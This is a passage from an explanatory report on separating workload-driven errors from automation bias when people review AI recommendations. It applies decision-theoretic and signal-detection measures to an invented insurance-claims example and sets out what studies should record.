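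The framework also assumes that people can make their own prediction for each case and that they consult the AI before deciding. Guo and colleagues say reliance is hard to conceive of without these assumptions. The insurer's reviewer has no prediction for a file she never opened, so *γ* is undefined for that claim. Asking her to make one first would change what she does. In a third reanalysis, of a 2021 experiment on predicting rearrests, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the case and the AI's prediction together, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

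Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set a stricter condition for calling people biased. Participants must have enough information, including how the researchers will score their answers, for an ideal decision-maker to work out the best response. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met this condition.

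Their approach leaves a place for overload. They distinguish between failing to extract the relevant information from a display and failing to choose well with the information extracted. A reviewer who had no time to open the surgeon's letter failed in the first way, but so did one who had time and didn't bother, so the distinction alone doesn't separate overload from reliance.

More recent work has refined the ideal without adding a time limit. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a piece of information could add to what people's decisions already reflect. If *D* stands for those decisions and *V* for the extra information, its value is

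*R*(*D* and *V* together) − *R*(*D* alone),

where *R* is the best expected score from using whatever is in the brackets. Suppose 5% of the insurer's recommendations are wrong. If a reviewer approves them all, 95% of her decisions are right, and the contents of the files could add 5 points. If she opens a random fifth of the files and corrects the mistakes she finds, the rest of the files could still add 4 points. This is a good way to measure what an insurer loses by leaving files unread. The 4 points are the same, however, whether she ran out of time or stopped early.

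*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of an AI's advice by how much it could help if people used it optimally. It notes that people may misinterpret advice or give it too much or too little weight. Those are mistakes in using information, but an overloaded operator may never reach the point of using it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Another approach uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen. In this theory, how well people can tell a signal from noise is separate from how much evidence they want before they report one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

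For the insurer, a hit is overruling a wrong recommendation and a false alarm is overruling a right one. If *H* and *F* are the rates of each, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is higher when a reviewer distinguishes right from wrong recommendations better. The criterion, *c*, is higher when she is more reluctant to overrule the software.

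Errors caused by overload seem separable from automation bias, because overload might reduce people's sensitivity to problems, while automation bias would make them reluctant to overrule the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) supports the point about overload, since it lists too little time to view information among the things that stop people from noticing a problem.

Studies that report only how often people follow wrong advice, and not how often they overrule right advice, can't distinguish lower sensitivity from greater reluctance to overrule. In the invented experiment, reviewers overrule 85% of wrong recommendations with the short queue and 55% with the long one. Suppose that with the short queue they also overrule 5% of right recommendations, so that *d′* is 2.7 and *c* is 0.3. If this false alarm rate falls to 0.5% with the long queue, their sensitivity (*d′*) hasn't changed, and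 they have only become more reluctant to overrule. If it rises to 23%, their criterion (*c*) hasn't changed, and they have become much worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show that measuring sensitivity and criterion separately can reveal a bias that accuracy misses. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some people worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, depending on the design.

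A signal in this experiment was a theme, not a mistake by the AI, so the lower criterion doesn't directly measure willingness to overrule the AI. People given a plain recommendation decided in 28.9 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 for those who explored the evidence without one, which fits the idea of a shortcut. But Benk and Miller changed only the design of the help, so their results don't show how a heavier workload would affect the criterion.

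Interpreting a change in the criterion as bias is risky for another reason. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and gives a formula for the best one. A checker should intervene when the evidence for an error is stronger than

*β** = [Pr(right) / Pr(wrong)] × [(value of leaving right work alone + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

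If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the first ratio is 19. If missing a wrong one matters four times as much as overruling a right one, counting both the benefit of correct decisions and the harm of errors, *β** is 19/4, or 4.75. In the standard model, the best value of *c* is the natural logarithm of *β** divided by *d′*. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.7, that is 0.58. If a heavy load reduces her sensitivity to 1.5, it rises to 1.04. She *should* become more reluctant to overrule the software, because her own doubts have become less reliable, so only a shift beyond 1.04 would be over-reliance.

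A more basic problem is that unopened files distort both *d′* and *c*. Suppose a full check catches 95% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overrules 1% of right ones, which gives a *d′* of 4.0 and a *c* of 0.3. The reviewer's diligent colleague checks 80 of her 400 claim files this well and approves the others unread. Across the whole queue, she overrules 19% of wrong recommendations and 0.2% of right ones. Her *d′* appears to have fallen to 2.0 and her *c* to have risen to 1.9, although she was as perceptive and as willing to overrule as before on every file she opened. To avoid mistaking a shortage of time for a change in either trait, researchers would have to calculate these figures separately for the files people opened.

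Experiments with few planted mistakes need a further correction. Someone who catches all six mistakes has a hit rate of 100%, which makes *z* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of mistakes, which turns 6/6 into 6.5/7, or 93%. It also advises estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

### What a study should record

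Readers who disagree about whether overload errors count as automation bias could still use the same study if it recorded how long people spent on each case, how long a proper check takes, what evidence they opened, and how well people do without the automation at the same workload.

An average time per case does not show how well an operator checked the cases. The diligent colleague's 80 full checks average out at 72 seconds per claim. Someone who glances at every file for 72 seconds has the same average but has checked none of them properly. More time also doesn't always mean better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were more likely to resist wrong advice, but also more likely to reject correct advice.

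To find out how long a proper check takes, researchers can time competent people as they check a sample of cases without a deadline, and count how many planted mistakes they find. They should report the spread of times as well as the average, because a claim with one letter may take two minutes and a claim with a long medical history may take 20. Anyone who wants to exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload can then choose a limit and apply it. This is much easier if the study includes several workloads, because readers can't tell from only a very light workload and an impossible one how the measured rate of bias changes near their own limit.

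A record of the evidence people opened shows whether they used the time they had. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend tracking such behaviour alongside the usual measures, because someone who relies heavily on an AI and rarely checks it may be over-relying even when her answers are right. They also say that people may stop checking when a task demands more time and capacity than they have, and they treat this as a cause of overreliance. Their measure would therefore count many overload errors as overreliance unless researchers compared the checks people made with the checks they had time to make.

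Unaided performance is the hardest of the four to obtain in a real workplace. The insurer could hide the software's recommendation on a small random sample of claims in each reviewer's ordinary queue and have the reviewer decide them without it. Reviewers might give those claims extra attention, but the insurer would see this in the time recorded for each case. To measure errors after wrong advice, the insurer could also plant some wrong recommendations, as long as it corrected the decisions before they affected any patient.

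The study should publish these records case by case and mark which recommendations were right and which were wrong, because readers can't break down a single rate afterwards. With the case records, one reader could calculate the matched difference at each workload, another could exclude shifts with more than twice the work that fits in them, and a third could count only the files that reviewers had time to open but didn't.
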